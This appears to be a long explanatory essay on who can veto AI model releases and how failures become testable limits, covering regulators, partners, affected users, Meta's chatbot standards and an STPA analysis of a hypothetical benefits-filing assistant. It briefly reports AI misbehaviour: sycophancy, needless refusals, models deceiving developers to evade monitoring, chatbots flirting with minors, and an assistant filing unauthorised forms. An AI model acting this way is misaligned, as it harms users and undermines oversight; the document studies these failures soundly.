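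The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

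### When a regulator acts after launch

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used privacy law to block two chatbots. On March 31, 2023, it announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models, and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age confirmation step for users.

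In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante called this reply "completely insufficient" and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so anyone in Italy could still run a downloaded copy.

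Both orders concerned personal data, not how dangerous the models were. A regulator can stop a model for reasons the company's safety tests never covered. The regulator's leverage depends on what the company stands to lose in the country. OpenAI had far more reason than DeepSeek to fix the problem and return.

### Partners with a right to approve

A business partner can hold a veto by contract. In 2021 OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, began setting up a joint Deployment Safety Board. They had agreed that neither would deploy a model above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4, without the board's approval. On paper, this veto is stronger than any power OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, because each company could stop the other.

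The board seems to have failed an early test. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it first.

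Microsoft could do this because it already had the model on its own computers. A contract can make a launch a breach, but it cannot physically stop a partner that holds a working copy, and the other side may not hear of the launch. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's management did not tell its own board of directors about the missed approval, and a director learned of it from an employee in a hallway. It is unclear whether the joint board still operates, since the two companies have loosened their partnership.

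### How a business customer refuses a version

Customers usually can't stop a release, but they can often decline to use it. A company that builds on a model through an API can specify a dated version in its software instead of a name that always points to the newest one. Its staff run each new version on their own tasks, compare the results with the old version's, and switch only if they are satisfied. A hospital could keep the old model for drafting patient letters if the new one drafts them worse, even if the new one is better at everything else.

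A customer can refuse a new version only until the provider retires the old one. In 2025 Anthropic promised API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A large customer can negotiate for longer notice, early access for testing, or the right to leave the contract without penalty. A customer that runs a model with published weights on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes.

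People who use a chatbot directly have less choice, but they can complain in large numbers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. GPT-5 stayed in release, but those subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, which for their own use was much the same as stopping the new model.

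### Should a government have a veto?

The main argument for a government veto is that the public bears most of the risk of a disaster but has no say in executives' decisions. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the Senate asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency is limited to what companies allow. A rule that applied to every developer would also ease the competitive pressure on those that want to wait. Recalling a model does little once its weights are public, so for some models the government would have to act before release.

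Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 days after launching it. Hours later, the company still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

Opponents worry about who will use the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access before an election and withholds it from the other's. Officials could do this without a ban, by approving some customers faster than others. Just Security reported speculation that the June letter had singled out Anthropic because of the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the suspicion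 is hard to dispel when the order is secret.

Delay also has drawbacks. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. A US veto cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model, though it could still give defenders some time to fix their software first.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a government release gate is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An understaffed agency would have to approve models without adequate review or delay them. The institute thinks government testers might still be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

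There is a strong case for letting governments veto models that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, but a weak case for how the US government used its power in June. Many critics of its actions accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. One of them, the Center for American Progress, wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, provided that officials disclose their actions and courts can review them. If such a law had been in force, Anthropic could have seen the evidence against Fable 5 and challenged it before a judge, and OpenAI would have known what GPT-5.6 had to pass.

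## How the people with a stake are identified

Governments, business partners and large customers can get an AI company's attention because they control something it needs. Most people a model affects have no such leverage, and many never use the model. For example, a landlord might pay for a model that ranks applicants for a flat, and the lowest-ranked applicant may not know the model exists. That applicant is an affected user, meaning someone who bears the consequences of a model's behaviour, whether or not they use or pay for it.

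The team can't weigh the applicant's objection until someone realises that the applicant might have one. Teams can use several methods to work out who has a stake, and each tends to miss particular people.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of whose claims managers take seriously. They called this priority "salience" and argued that it depends on three attributes. Power is the ability to make a company do something it otherwise wouldn't, through force, money or reputation. A claim has legitimacy if society regards it as proper, and urgency if it is both important to the person making it and unable to wait. The more of these attributes managers see in someone, the more attention they pay. The theory gives a name to each combination:

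| Attributes | Name | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Dormant | A cloud provider that hosts the model and takes no interest in its behaviour |
| Legitimacy | Discretionary | A university group that studies the model |
| Urgency | Demanding | A user who writes in every day about a change of font |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | A large investor |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | A hacker who threatens to publish stolen weights |
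| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | The applicant at the bottom of the landlord's list |
| All three | Definitive | A regulator that has opened an investigation |

Most affected users are in the dependent group. Mitchell, Agle and Wood's example was the people living near the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. They had a legitimate and urgent claim but needed the courts and the state government to enforce it.

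A team that works through the table gets a ranking of the people around it and a rough idea of who needs an ally. But the theory describes whom managers notice, who may not be the people they should listen to, and managers at different levels can rank the same group differently. The ranking also leaves out anyone the team hasn't thought of. One later revision dropped urgency from the test of who has a stake and relied mainly on whether the claim is morally legitimate. This helps the flat applicant, who can hardly press an urgent claim against a model they have never heard of.

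In practice, a stakeholder's power often matters most. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) interviewed a practitioner who had warned management of significant risks to a vulnerable group. Management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

### Mapping who bears the impact

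The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends describing the system first, then working out whom it could affect. In the "Map" stage of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, a team writes down what the system is for, where and by what types of people it will be used, and how it could help or harm individuals, communities and society. The team then estimates how likely and how large each impact is, using evidence from similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It also names staff to keep in regular contact with the people concerned.

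The result is a documented list of impacts, which should be enough for a first "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a commentary from an American privacy group, notes that the Map stage also recommends choosing a solution without AI where that would be more trustworthy. It recommends stopping deployment when the risk exceeds what the organisation will tolerate.

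The flat applicant would probably appear on such a map. Being on it doesn't give the applicant a right to be heard, because the organisation sets its own risk tolerance and its executives make the decision. For a later stage, NIST recommends consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". NIST is now revising the framework.

Stakeholder mapping works best for a product with one purpose. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard from the engineering body IEEE that lists the people an autonomous car might affect, including taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Nobody could finish such a list for a general-purpose model that writes code, discusses symptoms and ranks tenants, and the developer may not even know that a landlord is using it.

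A map that starts from the intended use can also leave out people who were involved earlier. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, such as activists and those whose data trained the model. Data contributors often have not consented to this use, and their grievance exists before the product has any users.

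Small companies may need a quicker method. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that medical AI firms ask in each planning meeting whether the work affects anyone outside the company, such as patients or clinicians. Only work that does goes through an ethical review. Asking takes almost no effort, but the answer depends on who attends the meeting. A company executive, three AI ethics researchers, a consultant and a professor designed the framework in weekly meetings that included no patients.

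### Who gives advice and who must approve

Once a team knows who has a stake, it has to decide what each person may do. Project managers often use a responsibility chart called RACI, after the four roles it assigns for each task. The people *responsible* do the work, and one *accountable* person approves it and answers for the result. Those *consulted* give an opinion beforehand, and those *informed* hear about the decision.

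At OpenAI, for instance, the staff who write the reports on a model are responsible, the chief executive is accountable, the Safety Advisory Group is consulted, and the public is informed through the system card. Writing these roles down prevents a common misunderstanding, in which reviewers believe they have a veto while executives believe they have asked for advice.

RACI has no separate role for someone who doesn't run a project but can stop it. RAPID, an alternative from the consulting firm Bain, separates people who must *agree* to a recommendation before it goes forward from those who only give *input*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval the company's 2025 policy required, would fit the *agree* role.

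These charts work well for sorting people who already have a part in the process. The person applying for a flat has no job title, so is likely to be left off. Someone inside the company also decides how widely to consult. When Kallina and colleagues asked 130 AI practitioners who decided this, 44% named the developers, 35% top executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named a person in charge of ethics.

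### How affected users reach a release decision

The most direct route is consultation, in which a company asks people for their views before it decides. Consultation cannot stop a release unless the company has promised to follow the result, and it may change little if it comes late. *The Right to AI* (2025), a position paper that reviews nine participatory projects, warns that people often find delayed consultation tokenistic because they can no longer influence the basic design. In one of the nine projects, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff worked together to design an algorithm for allocating donations, and reported that they trusted and understood it better as a result.

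Some companies ask experts instead. In October 2025 OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on healthy use of its products. The council can't block a release, and OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Clinicians and researchers may spot a pattern that no single user could see, but users did not choose them and can't replace them.

User feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot, reaches developers in far greater volume. It gives users no formal power to stop a release, although subscribers' complaints persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. It also leaves out everyone who isn't a user. Training on these ratings can make a model worse. OpenAI concluded that doing so had probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, since people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

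A complaint can describe a particular harm in more detail than a rating can. It can't stop a deployment by itself, but it may prompt a regulator, a journalist or a senior manager to act. The person complaining has to know that a model was involved, so our applicant could complain only if the landlord mentioned it.

An impact assessment makes the organisation responsible for identifying the people its system could affect. Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, its data and its possible effects on people's rights, health and finances. The score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision. As first issued in 2019, Canada's directive required approval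 from the department's most senior official for a Level III system and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for a Level IV system.

The assessment can stop a system only if those officials refuse. The department scores its own project, and affected people don't have a vote, though they can challenge the published assessment. The rule doesn't apply to private companies releasing their own models.

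Lawsuits are the main way affected people can force an organisation to stop using a system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. Civil rights groups and a trade union brought the case, so the people under suspicion did not have to fund it alone. But the ruling came more than five years after the Netherlands passed the legislation behind the system.

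A lawsuit can also change a product without stopping it. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They sought damages and a court order requiring safeguards such as parental controls. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, while the case was still pending.

### How often participants change or block a system

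Before launch, people outside a company rarely influence more than the details. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports a review of 80 research articles on participatory AI projects, along with interviews with 12 of their authors. All 80 projects let participants help shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Eight gave participants input into the technical core, such as the features the model used or the threshold for a decision.

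These figures could be too high or too low. The sample consists of projects that set out to involve people, so ordinary commercial development probably involves them less. But if a community talked a team out of using AI, there would be no AI project to write about. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that people seldom publish evidence about systems that never materialise.

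Studies suggest that involvement is narrower in commercial practice. Of the 130 practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues surveyed, 58% had involved typical users. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who were not users, but 11% had involved them. Practitioners who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve it. The survey relied on volunteers, mostly from an online research panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for leading AI companies.

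The evidence from AI labs is more limited. *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with nine practitioners at commercial labs and three outside experts. According to Kallina and colleagues' summary, the practitioners knew what good public participation looked like but rarely saw it in practice. Many had been recruited because they were already interested in the subject, so their colleagues may well do less to involve the public.

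Affected people seem to have more success stopping a system after it launches. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Feedback from outsiders, including public backlash and criticism from advocacy groups, contributed to about half of these decisions, and legal concerns to about two-fifths. Organisations had deployed 85% of the systems before abandoning them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), an earlier study of such cases, found that some owners abandoned their systems within days of release, while others took months or years.

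Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, because a database of controversies is bound to contain many systems that caused a public row. The practitioners described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have abandoned. Problems in development, such as poor data, played a part in 14 cases, outside feedback in eight and ethical concerns in only three. The survey is small, but it suggests that an objection raised before launch may have more influence if it comes with evidence that the system doesn't work or costs too much.

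Abandonment can also be temporary or partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue dropped facial analysis from its screening software but kept the rest.

### Should affected people have a binding say?

Supporters of a binding say argue that people who bear the consequences of a decision should have some control over it. Kallina and colleagues reviewed guidance on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including governments and civil society groups, and found that 26 recommended involving people partly to redistribute decision-making power. Supporters also argue that affected people know about harms developers would miss. A caseworker at a housing charity might see at once that a model marking down applicants for moving often will mark down people who have fled a violent partner. The caseworker could also share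 that knowledge as an adviser, but the company would be free to ignore it.

The hardest objection to answer is about representation. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. One researcher admitted that the team had started "with the people we could easily contact" and left out those it most wanted to benefit. Affected people also disagree with each other. A survey of 1,500 people for the PRISM dataset, another of the projects in *The Right to AI*, found cultural disagreements about how AI should behave. An applicant with no references might prefer the model to a landlord's gut feeling, and a panel that vetoed the model would overrule that applicant as well as the company.

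A company can't safely share evidence about weapons or hacking with a large panel, so confidentiality is a serious obstacle in those cases. It is a much weaker excuse for keeping tenants from seeing how a model ranks them.

Speed is a problem because companies update models often and participants, as one interviewee put it, "have a life to live". In one welfare project, each allocation had to happen within a minute or so, and participants trained models to choose on their behalf. A panel could avoid voting on every update by agreeing in advance what the model must not do, and stepping in only when a test suggests the model has done it.

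German works councils show that giving employees a binding say can work. Employees elect the council, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Council members have a legal duty to protect trade secrets. The process can be slow, and it can't stop a developer from releasing a system because it only covers how an employer uses one.

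It also depends on knowing exactly who the employees are. Tenants in one city could elect a panel in much the same way, but the people affected by a general-purpose model may number in the billions and have little in common. It is therefore easier to justify a veto over a particular use than over the whole release. A tenants' panel could stop landlords in its city from using a model to rank applicants, while everyone else kept using it to write code.

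## What each party counts as an unacceptable failure

A failure is unacceptable to someone if they would refuse the release because of it, however good the model was in other ways. A safety researcher, a lawyer, a product manager and a customer can all agree that a model must not fail badly but have different failures in mind. The researcher may be thinking of a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, the lawyer of a fine, the manager of a customer who gives up halfway through a form, and the customer of not being able to pay the rent.

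### Safety teams and catastrophe

OpenAI sets two thresholds for the harm its safety staff must prevent. The lower one, in its Frontier Governance Framework, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The threshold for "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework is far higher, which OpenAI says is meant to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

The lower figure closely follows the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a chemical attack that put 60 people in hospital and killed nobody could meet the state's definition but fall short of OpenAI's number. The law also counts harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime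 such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision. If a health chatbot recommended a fatal dose to 51 people in separate conversations and they all died, the law would not treat this as a catastrophe, even though enough people would have died to meet its threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number for the harm that counts as a "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves California's definition to a separate compliance document. The closest it comes to a figure is describing the new chemical and biological weapons of concern as those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

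Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "severe" risks from "significant" ones, which can arise at a lower level of ability. Google also reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if another company's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google admits that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

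Before a release, nobody can count the deaths a model might cause, so in practice safety teams rely on capability thresholds. They sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it has. OpenAI has done this because it could not rule out the possibility.

### Legal teams, breaches and lawsuits

A company can break the law without hurting anybody. A large developer violates SB 53 if it releases a new frontier model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments. It also violates the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A lawyer might therefore object to releasing a safe model if its system card is misleading.

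Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Some incidents must be reported even if nobody is hurt, such as when a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

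The European Union sets a much lower threshold. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, defines an incident as "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to one death or serious harm to one person's health. Serious harm to property or the environment also counts, as does a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of ten days for a death and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

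The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. An amending law took effect in July 2026 and extended the deadlines for these systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports.

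People can also sue a company that has broken no AI law. Parents sued OpenAI after their son's suicide, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes a separate suit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots, which have invented personalities, encouraged a teenager to kill his parents. A company may spend years fighting such a case even if it wins, so its lawyers have reason to object to behaviour that no statute forbids.

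### Product owners and unfinished tasks

Product owners worry about failures that nobody would report to a regulator. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when providers of high-risk systems must report incidents, defines a malfunction as a system's failure to work as intended or to meet the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. Misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime all qualify. Providers need not report them unless they cause serious harm, but any of them can drive customers away.

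An AI agent can fail while appearing to succeed. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the software company Sierra, tests agents on customer service tasks such as changing a flight. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the correct state, so a polite conversation that ends with the wrong booking counts as a failure.

Needless refusals are easy to mistake for caution. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues built in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Someone who gets a refusal may try a competitor or go without an answer. A model that needs five attempts, or an employee to check each result, may also cost too much to be worth running.

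Product owners usually object to a failure rate rather than a single failure, often because the rate is worse than the current model's or a competitor's. These concerns aren't purely commercial, since each failed task also leaves someone without help they needed.

### Affected users and the lack of a remedy

Affected users seldom write definitions of failure, so theirs have to be inferred from complaints, court cases and laws. A common one is wrongful denial. In an example from the Commission's draft, a credit scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, so a lender refuses them a loan, which the Commission treats as harm the system caused indirectly. But the Commission also advises in the draft that breaches of fundamental rights should be reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a system excludes everyone from certain neighbourhoods,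 so one person's wrongly refused loan might never appear in an incident report.

A wrong decision does far more damage when people cannot contest it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud through a computer system. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. EU data protection law gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by machine, including, in many cases, the right to have a person review the decision.

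Affected users would also refuse to accept the exposure of their private data. Some of that data, such as a diagnosis, can't be replaced after a leak the way a card number can. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* lists privacy violations among the incidents that financial firms would have to report under the AI Act.

Dependence is harder to define, because each message in a conversation may be harmless. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids* describes a serious case, in which a cognitively impaired man died from a fall while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that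 had flirted with him and given him a fake address. A dependent user can look like a success in a product owner's figures until something goes wrong, because they keep coming back.

### Rare disasters and everyday harm

The four definitions differ in how serious the harm is, how often it has to happen before someone objects, who suffers it, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Party | Severity | Frequency | Who is harmed | Can anyone undo it? |
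|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Mass death, or damage in the billions | Once is too many | The public, including people who never used the model | Rarely |
| Legal team | Anything from a missing report to a death | Once can be enough | The company and anyone it injures | The company can file a late report, but an injury may be permanent |
| Product owner | Usually small | A rate over many sessions | Customers and the company's revenue | Usually, if the customer comes back |
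| Affected users | Possibly ruinous for one person | Once, if it happens to them | The person and their family | Only if they notice it and someone has the power to correct it |

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so it can be used to compare the disasters the safety team worries about with everyday failures. Suppose one model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is 0.1 deaths on average. Another gives medical advice in a billion conversations, and one in every 100 million leads to a death, for a total of 10. The second model is 100 times worse by this measure, but only the first could meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

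A company still has good reasons to be stricter about the first model. It can correct bad medical advice after the first few deaths, whereas the attack might come without warning. It can also measure how often the advice is wrong, while the 1-in-10,000 figure is probably a guess that could be far too low. But the medical deaths still need their own limit, because a definition of failure that starts at 50 deaths in one incident doesn't cover them.

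Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whose losses count. The Commission's draft includes the loss of patient data or civil registries that nobody can reliably restore among its examples of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit can later pay what it owes, but the payment doesn't give a family evicted in the meantime its home back.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

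Several departments can approve chatbot behavior that parents would obviously consider a failure. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 14, 2025) revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

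The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to make admiring remarks about a child's body, even to an eight-year-old. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, or to describe sexual acts to a child during role play.

Meta was more careful on other subjects. Its bots could not give definitive legal, medical or financial advice with words such as "I recommend", according to a Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They could invent a false claim about a living person's health only if they added that it was untrue. Both rules look like protection against lawsuits, and someone reading mainly for legal risk might have found them reassuring.

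Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted the company had not enforced those policies consistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not check what had changed.

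Meta says the passages were a mistake, and a reviewer could easily miss a few lines in 200 pages. But the passages set a specific age cutoff and gave examples on both sides of it, which suggests that somebody had thought about where it belonged. One advocate denied in Common Dreams that it was an oversight. Meta has not said publicly who wrote the passages, which pages each department read, or whether anyone objected, so it is unclear whether the reviewers missed the problem or accepted it.

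Approval by several departments gave children little protection, perhaps because each department looked only for its own kind of failure. Lawyers might check for illegality, policy staff for political trouble, and engineers for rules they could train a model to follow. A passage could satisfy all of them and still horrify parents. A long list of approvers may also make things worse, because each can assume that another has checked the difficult parts.

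Meta had already heard warnings on behalf of the affected users. US senator Ed Markey told the company in 2023 that chatbots without proper safeguards were a serious threat to minors, and the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action issued an advisory four months before the Reuters story. Neither had any power over the standards, and Meta removed the passages only after a journalist asked about them.

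Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* would probably not catch a similar failure today. The framework, which Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta's wider reviews, including a mandatory risk review for new launches, cover how a chatbot behaves with children. Those reviews might catch the failure, but they would be more reliable if someone had the job of refusing launches on children's behalf.

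### An assistant that files benefit claims

In a hypothetical example, a company builds an AI assistant that advises people on welfare benefits. A claimant describes their circumstances in a chat. The assistant explains which benefits they may be entitled to, fills in the claim form and files it with the government's benefits agency, which decides the claim. Before releasing the assistant, the company asks each party what would make them refuse to approve its release.

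The safety and legal teams will both refuse to accept the assistant filing forms without the claimant's authorisation in more than 1 session in 1,000. The safety team objects to an AI system taking a serious action that nobody approved. The lawyers worry that a declaration to a government agency that the claimant never agreed to make could lead to a fraud investigation into an innocent person. This failure falls far short of any company's definition of a catastrophe, so the limit has to come from the ordinary launch review.

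The product owner wants the assistant to complete at least 85% of its tasks. If it completes fewer, too many claimants will give up or phone the helpline, and the assistant will not be worth its cost.

In 100,000 sessions with one task each, these limits would allow up to 100 unauthorised forms and 15,000 unfinished tasks. Most people with an unfinished task can try again or fill in the form themselves. But the overall completion rate can hide a group that the assistant never helps. If one claimant in ten is self-employed, the assistant could fail every one of them and still complete 90% of its tasks.

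Claimants most fear a wrongful refusal that they cannot contest. If the assistant enters the wrong income and the agency turns down a valid claim, the claimant at least receives a decision and can probably appeal it. Someone is worse off if the assistant wrongly tells them they are not entitled to anything and they never apply, because they have no decision to appeal. They may not discover the mistake for years, and by then the agency may not pay everything they missed.

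Neither of the company's limits would catch the wrong advice. The assistant has filed no form without permission, and if the product owner counts a task as complete once the claimant has an answer, the wrong advice helps the assistant reach 85%. The claimants' fear can block a release only after someone turns it into a test with a limit.

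## Turning a failure into a test with a limit

Even if everyone at the company building the benefits assistant agrees that it must not file forms without permission, they still have to decide what counts as permission, how a tester would notice that it was missing, and how many unauthorised forms are too many. Safety engineers in industries such as aviation have methods for deriving a checkable rule from an accident they want to prevent, but choosing how many violations to allow takes a separate argument.

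### From a loss to a rule

One of these methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*. It suits systems whose parts can each work as designed and still combine to cause an accident.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be damage to anything a stakeholder values, including life, money, reputation and private information. Managers, regulators or customers may draw up the list, so the method does little for affected users nobody thought of. For the benefits assistant, one loss is a claimant facing a fraud investigation over a declaration they never agreed to make.

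The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a town, but they can control whether the plant releases any, so the release is the hazard. The company cannot control whether the benefits agency investigates a claimant, but it can control what the assistant files, so the hazard is that the agency receives a form the claimant did not authorise. Leveson and Thomas advise against describing a hazard with words like "unsafe", because such words don't define the dangerous condition.

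Negating the hazard gives the constraint that the system must not file a form the claimant has not authorised. A second constraint can limit the damage if the system violates the first. For example, the company must detect and withdraw an unauthorised form before the agency decides the claim.

The next step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The claimant instructs the assistant, the assistant sends a command to a filing tool, and the tool submits the form to the agency and returns a receipt. Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw. If the receipt goes only to the assistant, the claimant may never find out that the assistant filed anything.

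For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could cause a hazard.

| How a command can go wrong | The assistant's command to file a form |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | It files a form for a claimant who was only asking what they might receive |
| Not given when needed | It misses the deadline for an approved form, or wrongly tells a claimant that there is nothing to claim |
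| Given too early, too late or out of order | It files before the claimant has finished correcting their income |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because filing is a single act |

A team worried about the assistant doing too much could easily have overlooked the claimant who is wrongly told there is nothing to claim. That mistake doesn't produce an unauthorised form, so it matches no hazard on the list. The *STPA Handbook* treats such a mismatch as a sign that the list may be incomplete, and the analysts should add the missing hazard.

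*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for turning each entry into a rule: a particular controller shall not give a particular command in a particular situation. For unauthorised filing, the rule is that the assistant shall not file a form when the claimant has not approved its final version.

Finally, the analysts work out why the assistant might break the rule, and each possible cause can become a test case. For example, the assistant might take "that sounds right" as permission to file when the claimant was only agreeing with an explanation, or it might change the rent figure after the claimant approved the form.

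### Where the number comes from

Testers can now write sessions around each explanation and connect the assistant to a dummy filing tool, which records forms without sending them. A session fails if the tool records a version of a form that the claimant did not first approve in the conversation. The assistant fails the gate if more than 1 in 1,000 sessions fail, the limit that the safety and legal teams set.

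STPA does not supply the limit. In the STPA handbook's aircraft example, the plane must start to slow down within "TBD seconds" (to be determined) of landing. Analysts using STPA deliberately consider the worst case regardless of how likely it is, so they need another way to choose a tolerable failure rate.

A company could set the limit by working back from the harm. Suppose that one unauthorised form in 20 leads to a fraud investigation, and that the company will accept at most 5 such investigations in 100,000 sessions. It can then allow 5 × 20 = 100 unauthorised forms, or 1 in 1,000 sessions. But the company has to guess the 1 in 20 before launch. If the true figure is 1 in 5, those 100 forms would lead to 20 investigations.

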